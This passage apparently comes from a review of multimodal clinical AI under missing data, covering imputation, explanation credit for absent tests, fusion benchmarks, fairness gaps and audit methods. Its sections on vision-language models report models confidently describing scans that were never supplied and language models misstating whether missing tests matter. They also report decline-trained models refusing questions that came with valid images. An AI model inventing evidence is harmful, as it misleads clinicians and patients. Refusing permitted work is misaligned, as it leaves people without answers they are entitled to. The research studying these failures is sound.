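Hou and colleagues tested the placeholders in their system by predicting survival in colorectal cancer from pathology, radiology and clinical reports, using data from a study of 1,679 patients at four centres. With learned placeholders, the concordance index was 0.812. Replacing them with zeros lowered it to 0.711, removing the missingness indicators lowered it to 0.768, and no longer hiding modalities at random during training lowered it to 0.793.

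A gain of 0.101 is large and somewhat surprising, because the version with zeros still had the indicators. A placeholder that is the same for everyone adds only a constant to the next layer, and the network could in principle learn that constant from the indicator. Part of the gain may therefore reflect how easily each version trains. Hou and colleagues report no confidence intervals and no separate scores for patients who lacked a modality.

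*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) compared five strategies for handling missing modalities and found much smaller differences. The study used 307 ADNI participants with mild cognitive impairment and complete data. The model predicted which of them would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years, and 91 did. Kamalov hid every combination of four costly modalities, which were MRI, amyloid PET (which shows a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease), spinal fluid and genotype, but always kept cognitive tests and basic facts such as age. With some modalities hidden, the AUROC ranged from 0.881 to 0.897 across the strategies, compared with 0.907 to 0.916 on complete data.

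### Explanations that credit a test nobody performed

Kamalov's main question was whether explanations of the predictions gave credit to missing modalities. Developers often explain a prediction with Shapley values. To calculate a modality's share, they compare predictions with and without it for every combination of the other modalities, and average the differences. A substitute for a missing scan is still an input, so it can get credit too. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and measures it as

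phantom share = Σ |credit of each missing modality| / Σ |credit of each modality|.

Suppose cognitive tests raise a patient's predicted risk by 9 percentage points, the MRI raises it by 3, and the substitute for a missing PET scan lowers it by 3. The phantom share is then 3/15, or 20%.

| Strategy | AUROC with modalities missing | Phantom share |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.881 | 18% |
| Multiple imputation | 0.892 | 23% |
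| Average value with a missingness indicator | 0.897 | 12% |
| Learned placeholder | 0.893 | 14% |
| Leaving the modality out of the network's input | 0.895 | 13% |

The differences in AUROC were within the confidence intervals. Every strategy assigned some credit to missing modalities, and their share rose to between 28% and 45% when all four were missing. Amyloid PET received the most credit.

The result depends on the reference used to represent the absence of a modality. The table uses a sample of other patients. When Kamalov used the average patient instead, filling with averages appeared to produce no phantom attribution, because the filled-in values were identical to the reference values. A developer could report that zero as a success even though the model had not changed.

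A modality that is left out still receives credit, which is harder to explain. The credit may come from differences between the network's output for a shorter input and its average output over real scans. Kamalov suggests instead that the model responds to informative absence, since PET and spinal fluid are not missing at random in ADNI. But this model was trained on patients with complete data whose modalities were hidden at random, so absence was unrelated to the outcome during training.

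Kamalov then gave the predictions and credits to three small open-weight language models and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which together wrote 51,200 short reports addressed to a memory clinic physician. Some reports stated whether getting the missing test would change the assessment. Because the real results were available, Kamalov could check these statements by restoring the results and seeing whether the predicted risk moved by at least 10 percentage points.

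| Instructions | Missing modalities acknowledged, open models | Right about the value of a missing test, open models | Right about the value of a missing test, Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of what is missing | 48% | 39% | 17% |
| Missing modalities named | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| Template to fill in | 85% | 41% | 82% |
| Template, with claims checked and revised | 84% | 69% | 99.9% |

Naming the missing modalities solved much of one problem, but the language models still had no information about how the prediction would respond to a real result, so they guessed. In 71% of their statements, the open models claimed that a test would change the assessment, but it did so in 26% of cases. Kamalov could check these claims by restoring the hidden results. For a patient who never had a PET scan, a developer could only rerun the model on hypothetical results.

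Claims in the reports were also more likely to cite a missing test as evidence when the phantom share was higher. The odds doubled as the share went from 0 to 100%, so an increase from 10% to 20% would raise them by only about 7%. The open models also made the opposite error, stating in 3.0% of their reports on patients with complete data that an available test was missing. This never happened with the template, which has a field for missing modalities that can be set to "none".

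### Descriptions of scans that do not exist

General-purpose language models that accept images can report a finding even when no image arrives, for instance because an upload failed. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with 200 questions about images, without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer admitted that an image was missing or expressed uncertainty. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

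Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often, including heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt stated that one image was attached, so this test shows what the model produces when software wrongly reports a successful upload.

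Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain such answers as a form of imputation. Ordinary training never includes a question with its image missing, so nothing teaches the model what to do. They suppose that it averages over the images that usually accompany such a question:

P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question).

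This is the same calculation as averaging over many generated scans at Hospital B, except that the training images take the place of Hospital A's patients. Images are often added to training collections because they show something noteworthy, which would explain the lean towards disease. The formula is a hypothesis about how the models behave, and the experiments do not observe the averaging directly.

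How often a finding appears in training data seems to affect what models report even when an image is present. On real chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) found that models most often invented common findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and most often missed rare ones, including 71% of collapsed lungs. A second image can also lead models to invent findings. When *Trick-or-Treat* (2026) paired clinical photographs with mismatched X-rays, three leading models sometimes described findings that were not in the photograph but fitted the X-ray's diagnosis.

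Specialized models differ in what they invent. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) compared ten report generators on a blank X-ray. Five wrote reports without abnormal findings and five described disease. The paper calls a normal report a reasonable response, although asking for a valid image would be better. If a patient's scan failed to upload, a normal report could be as harmful as an invented tumour, because doctors might stop looking for a real one.

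Newer commercial models do better on blank images. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them with yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image showed a polyp. None reported a finding on a plain grey image. This test is easier than that of Asadi and colleagues, because the models had an image they could recognize as blank and could answer no.

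The same models did much worse when only the lesion was missing. Gurram and colleagues replaced the lesions in 219 images with artificial tissue, and the models still reported the finding in 41% to 62% of the images. Some erasures may have left traces, but the rate was still 43% on the 20 images that specialists judged successfully erased. The rest of the image and the wording of the question were apparently enough to suggest the lesion.

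Accuracy on standard tests does not reveal the problem. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six collections of image questions without the images. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it outscored the leading multimodal models on new questions from the same collection and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

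### Teaching a model to decline

A model can detect a missing image and still give a diagnosis. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with white rectangles and told the model that it could decline to answer. The model pointed out the blank image on 35 questions but gave a confident answer to 29 of those anyway. Asking whether it was sure did not help identify the unsupported answers, because it changed 52% of its answers without the image and 63% of those with it.

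Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open-weight models to decline. Each training question appeared with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an image from an unrelated field. The correct response to the last three was to decline. Before training, the models answered 45% to 88% of the questions with invalid images as if the image were valid, and afterwards 3% to 18%. These are the averages for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, over four training runs:

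| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answered with a blank image | 74% | 0.4% |
| Answered with an image from an unrelated field | 24% | 3.5% |
| Answered with a wrong image of the same kind | 38% | 24% |
| Declined with the correct image | 2.6% | 15% |

In a separate test, training the same model only on questions with correct images raised its rate of unsupported answers from 45% to 96%, so leaving out incomplete examples taught it to answer almost always. General practice at refusing did not solve the problem, because the rate was still 77% when the training examples paired unanswerable questions with valid images.

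The hardest case is a wrong image of the same kind, which in a hospital could be another patient's X-ray. The main drawback is that the model refuses too often. Across the four runs, it refused between 3.5% and 25% of questions with a correct image. When the researchers blurred correct images, one trained version's refusals rose from 29% to 63%. Hospitals with older or low-field scanners might therefore get more refusals from such a model, even for patients whose scans are on file.

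## How models built for incomplete inputs perform across patient groups

Developers can design a network to work with whichever modalities a patient has, instead of filling in missing scans. *Utility of Deep Learning to Address Missing Modalities* reviews 61 papers on medical imaging, of which 29 generate the missing image, 20 map the different kinds of image into a shared set of features, and 12 transfer knowledge between networks. A network that doesn't generate images still learns to interpret scans from the patients who had them.

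### Hiding modalities during training

Modality dropout trains a network to predict diagnoses from incomplete inputs. At each training step, the program hides some of the patients' modalities at random, the network predicts the diagnosis from the rest, and the program adjusts the network to reduce its errors. The hidden modalities can differ each time the same patient comes up, so over many steps the network trains on many combinations and should depend less on any single modality.

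The network also needs a rule for handling a missing modality. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) predicted death in intensive care from structured records, ECG measurements and radiology reports. Their fusion layer gives a missing modality a weight of zero and redistributes its weight among the others. For one version of the model, they also hid each patient's ECG measurements and radiology report, each with a probability of 20%, in addition to the data that were already missing.

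Dropout barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.8972 with it and 0.8969 without it. Dropout can help only if a model relies on inputs that may be missing, and the ordinary model relied little on the ECG and the report. Hiding both at test time changed its AUROC by only 0.0004.

Randomly hiding modalities during training also leaves fewer examples of a modality that is already rare. Only 19.6% of the patients had a radiology report in time, so hiding a fifth of those reports left the text encoder with about 16% of patients to learn from at any step. The gaps created this way are MCAR (missing completely at random), even when the real gaps are not. *A Flow Model with Low-Rank Transformers for Incomplete Multimodal Survival Analysis* describes dropout and similar strategies as coping with partial gaps but transferring poorly to sites where a whole modality is systematically absent.

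### Separating shared from modality-specific features

DrFuse, a network for hospital records and chest X-rays, splits the output of each encoder into two lists. One holds information that both modalities carry, and the other holds information that only one of them carries. Fluid in the lungs, for example, can lower the oxygen readings in the records and also show on the X-ray, while the outline of the heart shows only on the X-ray. In outline, training minimizes

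error in diagnosis + a × mismatch between the two shared lists + b × overlap between shared and specific lists,

where a and b set how much each penalty counts. The mismatch penalty makes the two shared lists interchangeable. If a patient has no X-ray, the shared list from the records stands in for both, and the model does without the X-ray's specific list. ShaSpec, a similar design, adds a classifier that has to work out from a specific list which modality it came from, which keeps those lists distinct.

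No training method can recover information found only in an X-ray for a patient who doesn't have one. If a disease shows in the records of one patient group but mainly on the X-rays of another, missing X-rays do more harm to the second group.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that decides how much each one counts:

prediction = Σ gate weight × expert's output,

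where the sum runs over the experts and the weights add up to 1. Flex-MoE activates experts according to the patient's observation pattern. Patients with only notes and blood results can go to one expert and patients who also have a scan to another, so each pattern has something close to its own formula while the encoders remain common to all.

*Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* (2026) uses separate routes for single modalities, pairs and all three together. If a modality is missing, the model switches off every route that needs it and reweights the others. Suppose the notes route has a weight of 0.3, the blood route 0.2, and the routes that need a scan 0.5 in total. Without the scan, proportional reweighting gives 0.6 to notes and 0.4 to blood. Without retraining, the notes route then carries twice the weight it had during training. The design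 lets developers see from the weights when a prediction rests on one modality.

If the only hospital with a particular pattern is small, its patients depend on the expert with the least training.

### Why the common modality dominates training

A network can accept incomplete inputs and still have a poor encoder for the rarer modality. This problem, called modality imbalance, follows from how networks learn. In an ordinary classifier, each patient sends a correction back to the encoders in proportion to

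predicted risk − outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one.

Suppose 100 ill patients all start with a predicted risk of 0.5, so the errors add up to 50. The records encoder improves quickly because everyone has records, and it soon raises the predicted risks to 0.9. Each remaining error is 0.1, so each patient's X-ray now gives the X-ray encoder only a fifth of the original correction. If 27 of the 100 patients have an X-ray, the errors that reach the X-ray encoder add up to 2.7. Training becomes very slow before that encoder has learned much.

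This also harms patients who have the modality. The model may miss an illness that shows only on an X-ray, even when the X-ray is on file.

Two training methods are meant to restore the balance between modalities. InfoReg identifies the early phase when the richer modality takes over and slows that modality's learning. AUG repeatedly gives the weaker modality extra training on the remaining errors. Both were designed for complete data, so using them on incomplete data requires replacing missing inputs with a substitute such as zeros.

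### The CareBench comparison

The CareBench benchmark tests DrFuse, ShaSpec, Flex-MoE, InfoReg, AUG and other models on the same patients. In *When Does Multimodal Learning Help in Healthcare?*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 26,947 intensive care stays of at least 48 hours at one Boston hospital. They had structured records for every stay, but a chest X-ray for only 7,149 (27%). Some X-rays may be missing only because the public X-ray collection covers fewer years than the records.

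The benchmark compares 17 models. Two use only the records, one uses only the X-ray, and 14 combine them. Eight of the 14 are designed to handle a missing X-ray, and the other six were given zeros in its place. Each model used the first 48 hours of data to predict which of 25 conditions a patient had, whether the patient would die in hospital, and how long the stay would last.

The main measure for the first two tasks is AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill, and recall is another name for sensitivity. For a small group, AUPRC is the average of the precision values measured each time the threshold drops just low enough to flag another ill patient. In the earlier example, the ill patients at Hospital A had predicted risks of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the healthy ones had 0.6 and 0.3. Precision is 1/1, 2/2 and then 3/4, so the AUPRC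 is 0.92. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about the share of patients who are ill, here 0.60, so AUPRC, unlike AUROC, depends on how common the disease is.

These are the AUPRCs of ten of the models. The Transformer is a network that relates measurements from different hours to one another.

| Model | Conditions, X-ray for all | Conditions, X-ray for 27% | Deaths, X-ray for all | Deaths, X-ray for 27% |
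|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, records only | 0.472 | 0.479 | 0.447 | 0.504 |
| X-ray only | 0.400 | 0.280 | 0.225 | 0.134 |
| Simple joining of encoder outputs | 0.489 | 0.485 | 0.433 | 0.500 |
| DrFuse (shared and specific features) | 0.493 | 0.484 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| ShaSpec (shared and specific features) | 0.481 | 0.485 | 0.453 | 0.500 |
| Flex-MoE (mixture of experts) | 0.485 | 0.484 | 0.438 | 0.507 |
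| M3Care (borrows features from similar patients) | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.445 | 0.499 |
| MedFuse (reads a sequence of any length) | 0.478 | 0.469 | 0.472 | 0.508 |
| AUG (balanced training) | 0.493 | 0.487 | 0.474 | 0.503 |
| InfoReg (balanced training) | 0.495 | 0.488 | 0.480 | 0.511 |

The two sets of patients differ in size and illness, so each fusion result should be compared with the best records-only model on the same patients. With complete data, the best fusion model scored 0.023 higher at predicting conditions and 0.030 higher at predicting deaths. With incomplete data, the gains were 0.009 and 0.007. Fusion barely improved predictions of length of stay in either set. Agreement with the true length, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.192 to 0.198 with complete data and from 0.204 to 0.213 with incomplete data.

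Yin and colleagues conclude that the benefit of fusion degrades rapidly unless a model is designed for incomplete inputs, but much of the decline may come from averaging in patients who have no X-ray. If an X-ray raises AUPRC by 0.023 for the 27% of patients who have one and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is about 0.006. The same calculation for predicting deaths gives 0.008. AUPRC does not average exactly this way, but the observed gains are so close to these figures that the X-ray may have kept most of its benefit for the patients who had one. Separate scores for patients with and without an X-ray would show whether it did, but the benchmark gives only one score for the whole cohort.

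The evidence for specialized designs is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. Of the eight models built for missing modalities, four beat the records-only Transformer at predicting conditions and two beat it at predicting deaths. Of the six models given zeros in place of missing modalities, four beat it on conditions and one on deaths. InfoReg, one of these six, had the highest AUPRC for deaths and tied for the highest for conditions.

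Yin and colleagues attribute the success of InfoReg and AUG to balanced training. This is plausible, since these two also had the best average ranks across the 25 conditions with complete data. However, M3Care, which does not use balancing, matched InfoReg on conditions in the incomplete data. The experiments also do not measure how well each model's X-ray encoder works by itself.

X-rays improve predictions more for some diseases than for others. With complete data, the best fusion model raised the AUPRC for congestive heart failure from 0.705 to 0.742, but for sepsis only from 0.566 to 0.576. At a hospital without X-rays, accuracy would therefore fall more for heart failure than for sepsis, and more in patient groups with higher rates of heart failure.

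### Raising absence from 0% to 80%

Yin and colleagues then raised the share of missing X-rays from 0% to 80%. InfoReg and AUG, which have no mechanism for missing modalities, lost accuracy more slowly than DrFuse and M3Care, which do. This is the benchmark's best evidence that balance is important.

The results are plotted as curves without printed values, but the scores for the 25 conditions together lie roughly between 0.45 and 0.50. The records-only Transformer scores 0.472 with complete data, so some fusion models apparently ended up worse than a model that never used X-rays. Because the experiment does not compare patient groups, it cannot show which groups' predictions got worse.

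### Larger gaps between racial groups

The benchmark measures fairness as the difference in score between the best-scoring and worst-scoring racial groups. Every fusion model had a larger AUPRC gap than the records-only Transformer. DrFuse, ShaSpec, SMIL and InfoReg also had larger gaps in sensitivity, false positives and calibration. InfoReg was among the least fair models by these measures, although it was also among the most accurate.

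The AUPRC gaps are hard to interpret because disease rates may differ between groups. Suppose a model catches 80% of ill patients in two groups, and adding an X-ray lowers the share of healthy patients it flags from 50% to 30% in both. Precision rises from 28.6% to 40.0% in a group where 20% are ill, and from 15.1% to 22.9% in a group where 10% are ill. The precision gap widens from 13.5 to 17.1 percentage points, although the X-ray reduced false alarms among healthy patients equally in both groups.

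Sensitivity does not depend on the disease rate in this way, so the four models with larger gaps on every measure are stronger evidence of a real disparity. In nearly all the models, the groups differed more in how often the model missed an illness than in how often it raised a false alarm.

All of these figures come from the 7,149 stays with an X-ray, so missing X-rays cannot have caused the gaps. The fairness results exclude the other 19,798 stays, in which a model has to make predictions without an X-ray. The benchmark shows that adding a modality can widen a gap between groups, but it does not show the effect of a missing modality, for example if one racial group had X-rays half as often as another.

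In one comparison in *MultiFair* (2025), a study of medical classifiers, two methods built for missing modalities had larger gaps between patient groups than three methods that balance modalities. The gaps in the share of patients flagged were 1.1 to 1.2 points for the missing-modality methods and 0.5 to 0.8 points for the balancing methods. The gaps in error rates were 2.5 points and 0.9 to 1.7 points, respectively. All of these gaps are small, but a method built for missing modalities is evidently not fairer by default.

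### Removing modalities at random at the time of use

In *The Multimodal Paradox*, Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues (2025) asked whether missing modalities make a model less fair. They used two emergency department datasets derived from MIMIC, predicting hospital admission in one and admission to intensive care within 24 hours in the other. They turned every modality into text, for example by having one model write a report on each X-ray and another describe each ECG, and then combined the encoded texts. When they ran the trained model, they hid each modality of each patient with a fixed probability.

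They report that accuracy and fairness both fell, even when only one or two less important modalities were missing. Their tables cover only models that use a single modality, and the results of removing modalities appear in graphs without numbers, so a reader cannot calculate how much either measure fell or whether the drop could be due to chance.

They also misinterpret the graphs. Their fairness measures are the share of patients flagged and the sensitivity, each calculated separately for every group. In one collection, both rose as the researchers added modalities, which they took as a sign of greater fairness. But fairness concerns the difference between groups. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% in each of two groups, the model has become less accurate, but the gap between them is still zero. The loss of accuracy is plausible, but the paper does not print the figures needed to show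 a loss of fairness.

The tables suggest how randomly removing modalities could hurt some patient groups more than others. A model that used only vital signs caught 69% of White patients who needed intensive care and 57% of non-White patients who did. One that used only the ECG caught 10% and 8%. The gap in a combined model may therefore depend on which modalities are left.

A small gap in sensitivity between patient groups can be worthless. The X-ray model for hospital admission flagged practically everyone, so its sensitivity was 99.9% for White patients and 100% for non-White patients. Its AUROC was 0.513, barely better than guessing.

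### Why random removal can hide unequal harm

Suppose a model catches 90% of ill patients who have a scan and 60% of those who don't, and two equally large groups have equally many ill patients. A researcher can remove half the scans in different ways:

| | Sensitivity, group 1 | Sensitivity, group 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each group loses the scan | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 2 lose it | 84% | 66% | 75% |

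The overall figure is the same in both cases, but the gap between groups is 0 in one and 18 points in the other. Removing modalities at random gives both groups the same rate of missing data by design, so it cannot reproduce a disparity that comes from unequal access.

Studies still commonly remove modalities at random. *No Modality Left Behind* (2025) starts with a complete dataset and randomly drops one modality from some of the patients, for example a quarter of them. *A cancer-type-aware framework for robust multimodal survival prediction under missing modalities* removes gene activity data and clinical text at random from 20%, 50% or 80% of patients. It describes this as reflecting gaps caused by cost and institutional protocols, but gaps with those causes would not be random.

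Testing models by deleting data from complete records has a further weakness, because patients with complete records may be unusual. *Cross‐Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models* excluded people who actually lacked a modality and then removed modalities from the rest. *Standardized Comparison of Clinical, Cognitive, Genetic, Neuroimaging, and Fluid Biomarkers* predicted Alzheimer's disease in ADNI participants, 40% to 58% of whom lacked PET or spinal fluid results. ADNI introduced PET in later phases and asked for separate consent to the spinal tap. Predictions were more accurate for participants who had these results, so testing only people with complete records would have overstated the models' accuracy for the whole cohort.

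Structured removal comes closer to reality, because the researcher decides which patients lose a modality according to age, sex, site or illness.

### Removing brain scans by age, sex and site

In *Handling Incomplete Multimodal Data in ASD Diagnosis*, Prity, Nahin and colleagues (2026) tried structured removal on data from 2,213 people at 36 sites, about half of whom had autism. Their model combines functional MRI data on which brain regions are active together with behavioural scores and basic facts such as age and IQ. If one modality is missing, a masked autoencoder reconstructs it from the other. During training, the model received both modalities 60% of the time and only one the other 40%.

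These are the AUROCs when the autoencoder fills in the missing scans:

| Who lost the brain scan | AUROC | Number of people given |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.876 | 2,213 |
| Everyone | 0.834 | Not given |
| Children under 12 | 0.838 | 1,847 |
| All women and girls | 0.821 | 1,812 |
| Everyone at five randomly chosen sites | 0.834 | 1,904 |

Prity and colleagues present the second row as part of a test of random masking, but that row removes everyone's scan. The study therefore has no test that removes scans from a random 18% of people, which would be the right comparison for removing them from the 401 women and girls.

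The result for sex is strange because removing the scans of 18% of people lowered the AUROC by 0.055, more than the 0.042 drop from removing everyone's. One possible explanation is that the reconstruction shifted the scores of all the women and girls in the same direction. The model could then still rank them well among themselves but would often rank them wrongly against men and boys.

The participant counts leave it unclear whether the AUROC covers everyone. The study has 1,812 male participants, exactly the number given for the removal of scans by sex. That number could be the people who still had scans, in which case the AUROC may cover everyone, or the people the researchers tested, in which case it leaves out the group that lost its scans. The figure for removal by age is also doubtful, because it implies that only 366 participants were under 12, although about half of the 2,213 belong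 to a collection with an average age of 11.8.

The study does not report AUROC, sensitivity or calibration separately for women and girls without scans. Prity and colleagues call the performance reasonable even in this worst case, but a single pooled score cannot show whether it was reasonable for that group.

They do report results by sex for complete data. Giving each sex its own final layers raised the AUROC from 0.871 to 0.891 for male participants and from 0.832 to 0.858 for female participants. The difference between the sexes shrank only slightly, from 0.039 to 0.033.

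The behavioural data may also make a missing scan look less serious than it would be elsewhere. They include scores from the ADOS, an assessment that clinicians use to diagnose autism, so the input already contains part of the diagnosis. A clinic that had neither a scanner nor staff trained in the ADOS could expect much worse results.

### Hospitals whose data really lack a modality

The most direct evidence would come from comparing patient groups across several hospitals, some of which never supply a modality that the model learned to use. Ismukhamedova and colleagues came closest. They trained their models at one Boston hospital and tested them without retraining on three outside databases: HiRID from Switzerland, MC-MED from Stanford, and the multi-hospital eICU. None of the three supplies ECG measurements or notes. These are the AUROCs for death within 30 days:

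| Model | Boston | HiRID | MC-MED | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.897 | 0.833 | 0.774 | 0.727 |
| Records, ECG and text | 0.897 | 0.832 | 0.775 | 0.722 |
| The same, with modality dropout | 0.897 | 0.804 | 0.773 | 0.725 |

Accuracy fell everywhere, but it fell just as much for the model that had never used an ECG or a note, so the missing modalities do not explain the decline. The structured records were a larger cause. In eICU, the researchers could reconstruct only 18.4% of the inputs the model expected. The lower score for dropout in HiRID is probably not a real effect, since averaging a different set of training runs changed the scores by as much.

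The choice of substitute mattered far more than dropout. When the researchers filled gaps with zeros during training and with averages at the outside hospitals, the AUROC in eICU was 0.594. Using the same rule in both places raised it to 0.727. The mismatch produces no error message and does not affect tests at the home hospital, so a developer could easily attribute the lower AUROC to differences between patients.

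Ismukhamedova and colleagues compared patient groups only in Boston, where the full model's AUROC was 0.853 for patients aged 80 or over and 0.897 overall. The model overestimated the average risk of Black patients by 2.4 percentage points and underestimated that of patients of other or unknown race by 3.0 points. These figures combine patients with and without an ECG, and the study did not repeat the comparison where the ECG was missing for everyone.

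Tests on outside databases often cover only the types of data that both databases contain. *MultiCardioNet*, a model that predicts deterioration of the heart and circulation, uses radiology text at its home hospital. Its developers could not match that text to anything in eICU, so they tested only the other parts of the model there. The test does not show how the complete model would perform at a hospital without the text.

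Some studies train models on data with real gaps instead of creating gaps by deleting data. *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* trained a model on whatever seven research cohorts had recorded and tested it on two others. A difference in accuracy between those cohorts could come from the missing data, the patients or the way each study made its diagnoses. *Pattern-Calibrated Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness* (2026) predicts deaths in MIMIC from records with gaps that arose in ordinary care, but the data again come from a single hospital.

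Real gaps in the data can also leave too few patients to compare groups. In *Handling missing modalities in multimodal survival prediction for non-small cell lung cancer*, Ruffini, Caruso and colleagues (2026) trained models on 179 patients without discarding anyone. The best model, which combined CT, tissue slides and clinical data, had a concordance index of 0.744. But only 60 patients had a tissue slide, and only 41 had all three modalities. The cohort included 50 women, so dividing those patients by sex and by which modalities they had would leave some groups with only a handful of people.

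## How to test a model for this problem, and what standards and regulators ask

Developers and hospitals can use ordinary patient records to check whether a model's accuracy is unequal across patients, as long as the test data include patients who lack some modalities. They start by counting which modalities are available for which patients and end by comparing the multimodal model with simpler ones.

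### Who has which modality

The auditor first tabulates the availability of each modality by site and patient group, counting only what staff would have had when they needed the prediction. Suppose two hospitals see 1,000 higher-income and 1,000 lower-income patients between them:

| | Higher-income patients with an MRI | Lower-income patients with an MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 720 of 800 (90%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
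| Hospital B | 0 of 200 | 0 of 700 |
| Both | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) |

Most of the gap exists because lower-income patients mainly attend Hospital B, which has no scanner. But Hospital A also scans its lower-income patients less often than its other patients, which would not show in a table without the site rows. The auditor should ask each hospital why data are missing, because the table looks the same whether a hospital never made a recording, withheld it or deleted it after a quality check.

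### What the observation pattern reveals

The next step is to predict each patient's site and group from the observation pattern alone. With a single optional modality, the auditor can calculate the result from the table:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share with the modality in one group − share in the other) / 2.

The pattern of missing modalities predicts the hospital with an AUROC of 0.92 and the income group with an AUROC of 0.76. Within Hospital A, the AUROC for income is 0.60, so the choice of hospital does not fully explain the link between missingness and income. With several modalities, the auditor would train a small classifier on the patterns and test it on other patients, because rare patterns can inflate its measured performance on the patients it was trained on.

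If the pattern of missing modalities predicts site or income with a high AUROC, a network could use that pattern as a stand-in for either one, though this does not prove that it does. Predicting the diagnosis from the same pattern shows how much of a model's accuracy could come from clinicians' ordering habits.

### Sensitivity and calibration for each combination

The auditor then runs the model and reports its results for every combination of pattern and patient group. In this example, 20% of patients are ill in each combination:

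| Patients | Ill | Ill patients flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Cases predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income, MRI | 144 | 130 | 90% (85–95%) | 145 |
| Lower income, MRI | 42 | 37 | 88% (78–98%) | 41 |
| Higher income, no MRI | 56 | 39 | 70% (58–82%) | 48 |
| Lower income, no MRI | 158 | 95 | 60% (52–68%) | 110 |

Overall, the model catches 84.5% of ill higher-income patients and 66% of ill lower-income patients. If it were equally accurate for both groups whenever they had the same modalities, it would still catch only 74% of ill lower-income patients, because fewer of them have an MRI. Unequal availability therefore explains 10.5 points of the 18.5-point gap. The other 8 points come from the model's lower accuracy for lower-income patients who have the same modalities as higher-income patients, and more scanners might not remove them.

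The last column shows a calibration problem. The model predicts 110 cases among lower-income patients without an MRI, but there are 158. Recalibration could correct that total but not supply the information a scan would have provided.

### How many ill patients an audit needs

The 8 points could also be due to chance. Among patients without an MRI, sensitivity differs by 9.5 points between the income groups, but the 95% interval for that difference extends about 14 points either way.

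For a single group, the approximate interval is

sensitivity ± 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of ill patients).

Healthy patients do not appear in the formula, so adding them does not make the estimate of sensitivity more precise. These are the intervals for a sensitivity of 80%:

| Ill patients | 95% interval | Patients needed if 10% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 points either way | 250 |
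| 100 | 8 points either way | 1,000 |
| 400 | 4 points either way | 4,000 |

The formula is rough for small groups. The Wilson interval is a better approximation, and it runs from 61% to 91% when a model catches 20 of 25 ill patients. Calibration is just as uncertain. If a model predicts 25 cases and 25 occur, the true ratio of actual to predicted cases could plausibly lie between about 0.7 and 1.5.

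Comparing sensitivity between two groups is even harder. If one group has 400 ill patients and the other has 25, the difference is uncertain by about 16 percentage points, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

The number of combinations to test also grows quickly. Three optional modalities can produce eight patterns of availability, which makes 80 combinations across five sites and two patient groups. An audit with 400 ill patients in each combination would need 32,000 in total. Even for a perfectly fair model, about four of the 80 confidence intervals would miss the true value by chance at the 95% level.

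It is more practical to choose a few important combinations in advance, such as patients with and without the most useful modality in each group, and merge the rest. The auditor should also decide beforehand what counts as failure. For example, a combination might pass only if the lower end of its interval for sensitivity is above 70%. A group with 25 ill patients and a sensitivity of 80% would fail under that rule, but would probably pass under a rule based only on statistically significant gaps.

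### Holding out sites and exchanging their patterns

In an ordinary random split, every hospital supplies both training and test patients, so learning each hospital's habits raises a model's test score. To estimate accuracy at a new hospital, developers leave out one site, train on the others, test on the excluded one, and repeat this for every site. The values used to fill in missing data and the threshold for flagging patients must come only from the training sites. With five sites, this produces five results, which is a weak basis for predicting accuracy at a sixth, however many patients each site has.

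A drop in accuracy at the held-out site may have nothing to do with missing modalities. When Ismukhamedova and colleagues moved their models to outside hospitals, accuracy fell just as much for the model that used only structured records. To separate the causes, an auditor can apply one site's observation patterns to another site's patients. Suppose the auditor hides every MRI at Hospital A, as if its patients had gone to Hospital B:

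| Patients | Modalities available | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | As at Hospital A | 86% |
| Hospital A | As at Hospital B | 71% |
| Hospital B | As at Hospital B | 62% |

The missing scans account for 15 points of the difference between the hospitals, and other factors, such as later diagnosis at Hospital B, account for 9.

This test also exposes a model that treats a missing modality as a sign of health. In the earlier example, a model trained at Hospital A predicted far too few cases at a hospital without a scanner. Hiding every scan from the model at Hospital A would reveal the same error before the model was used elsewhere.

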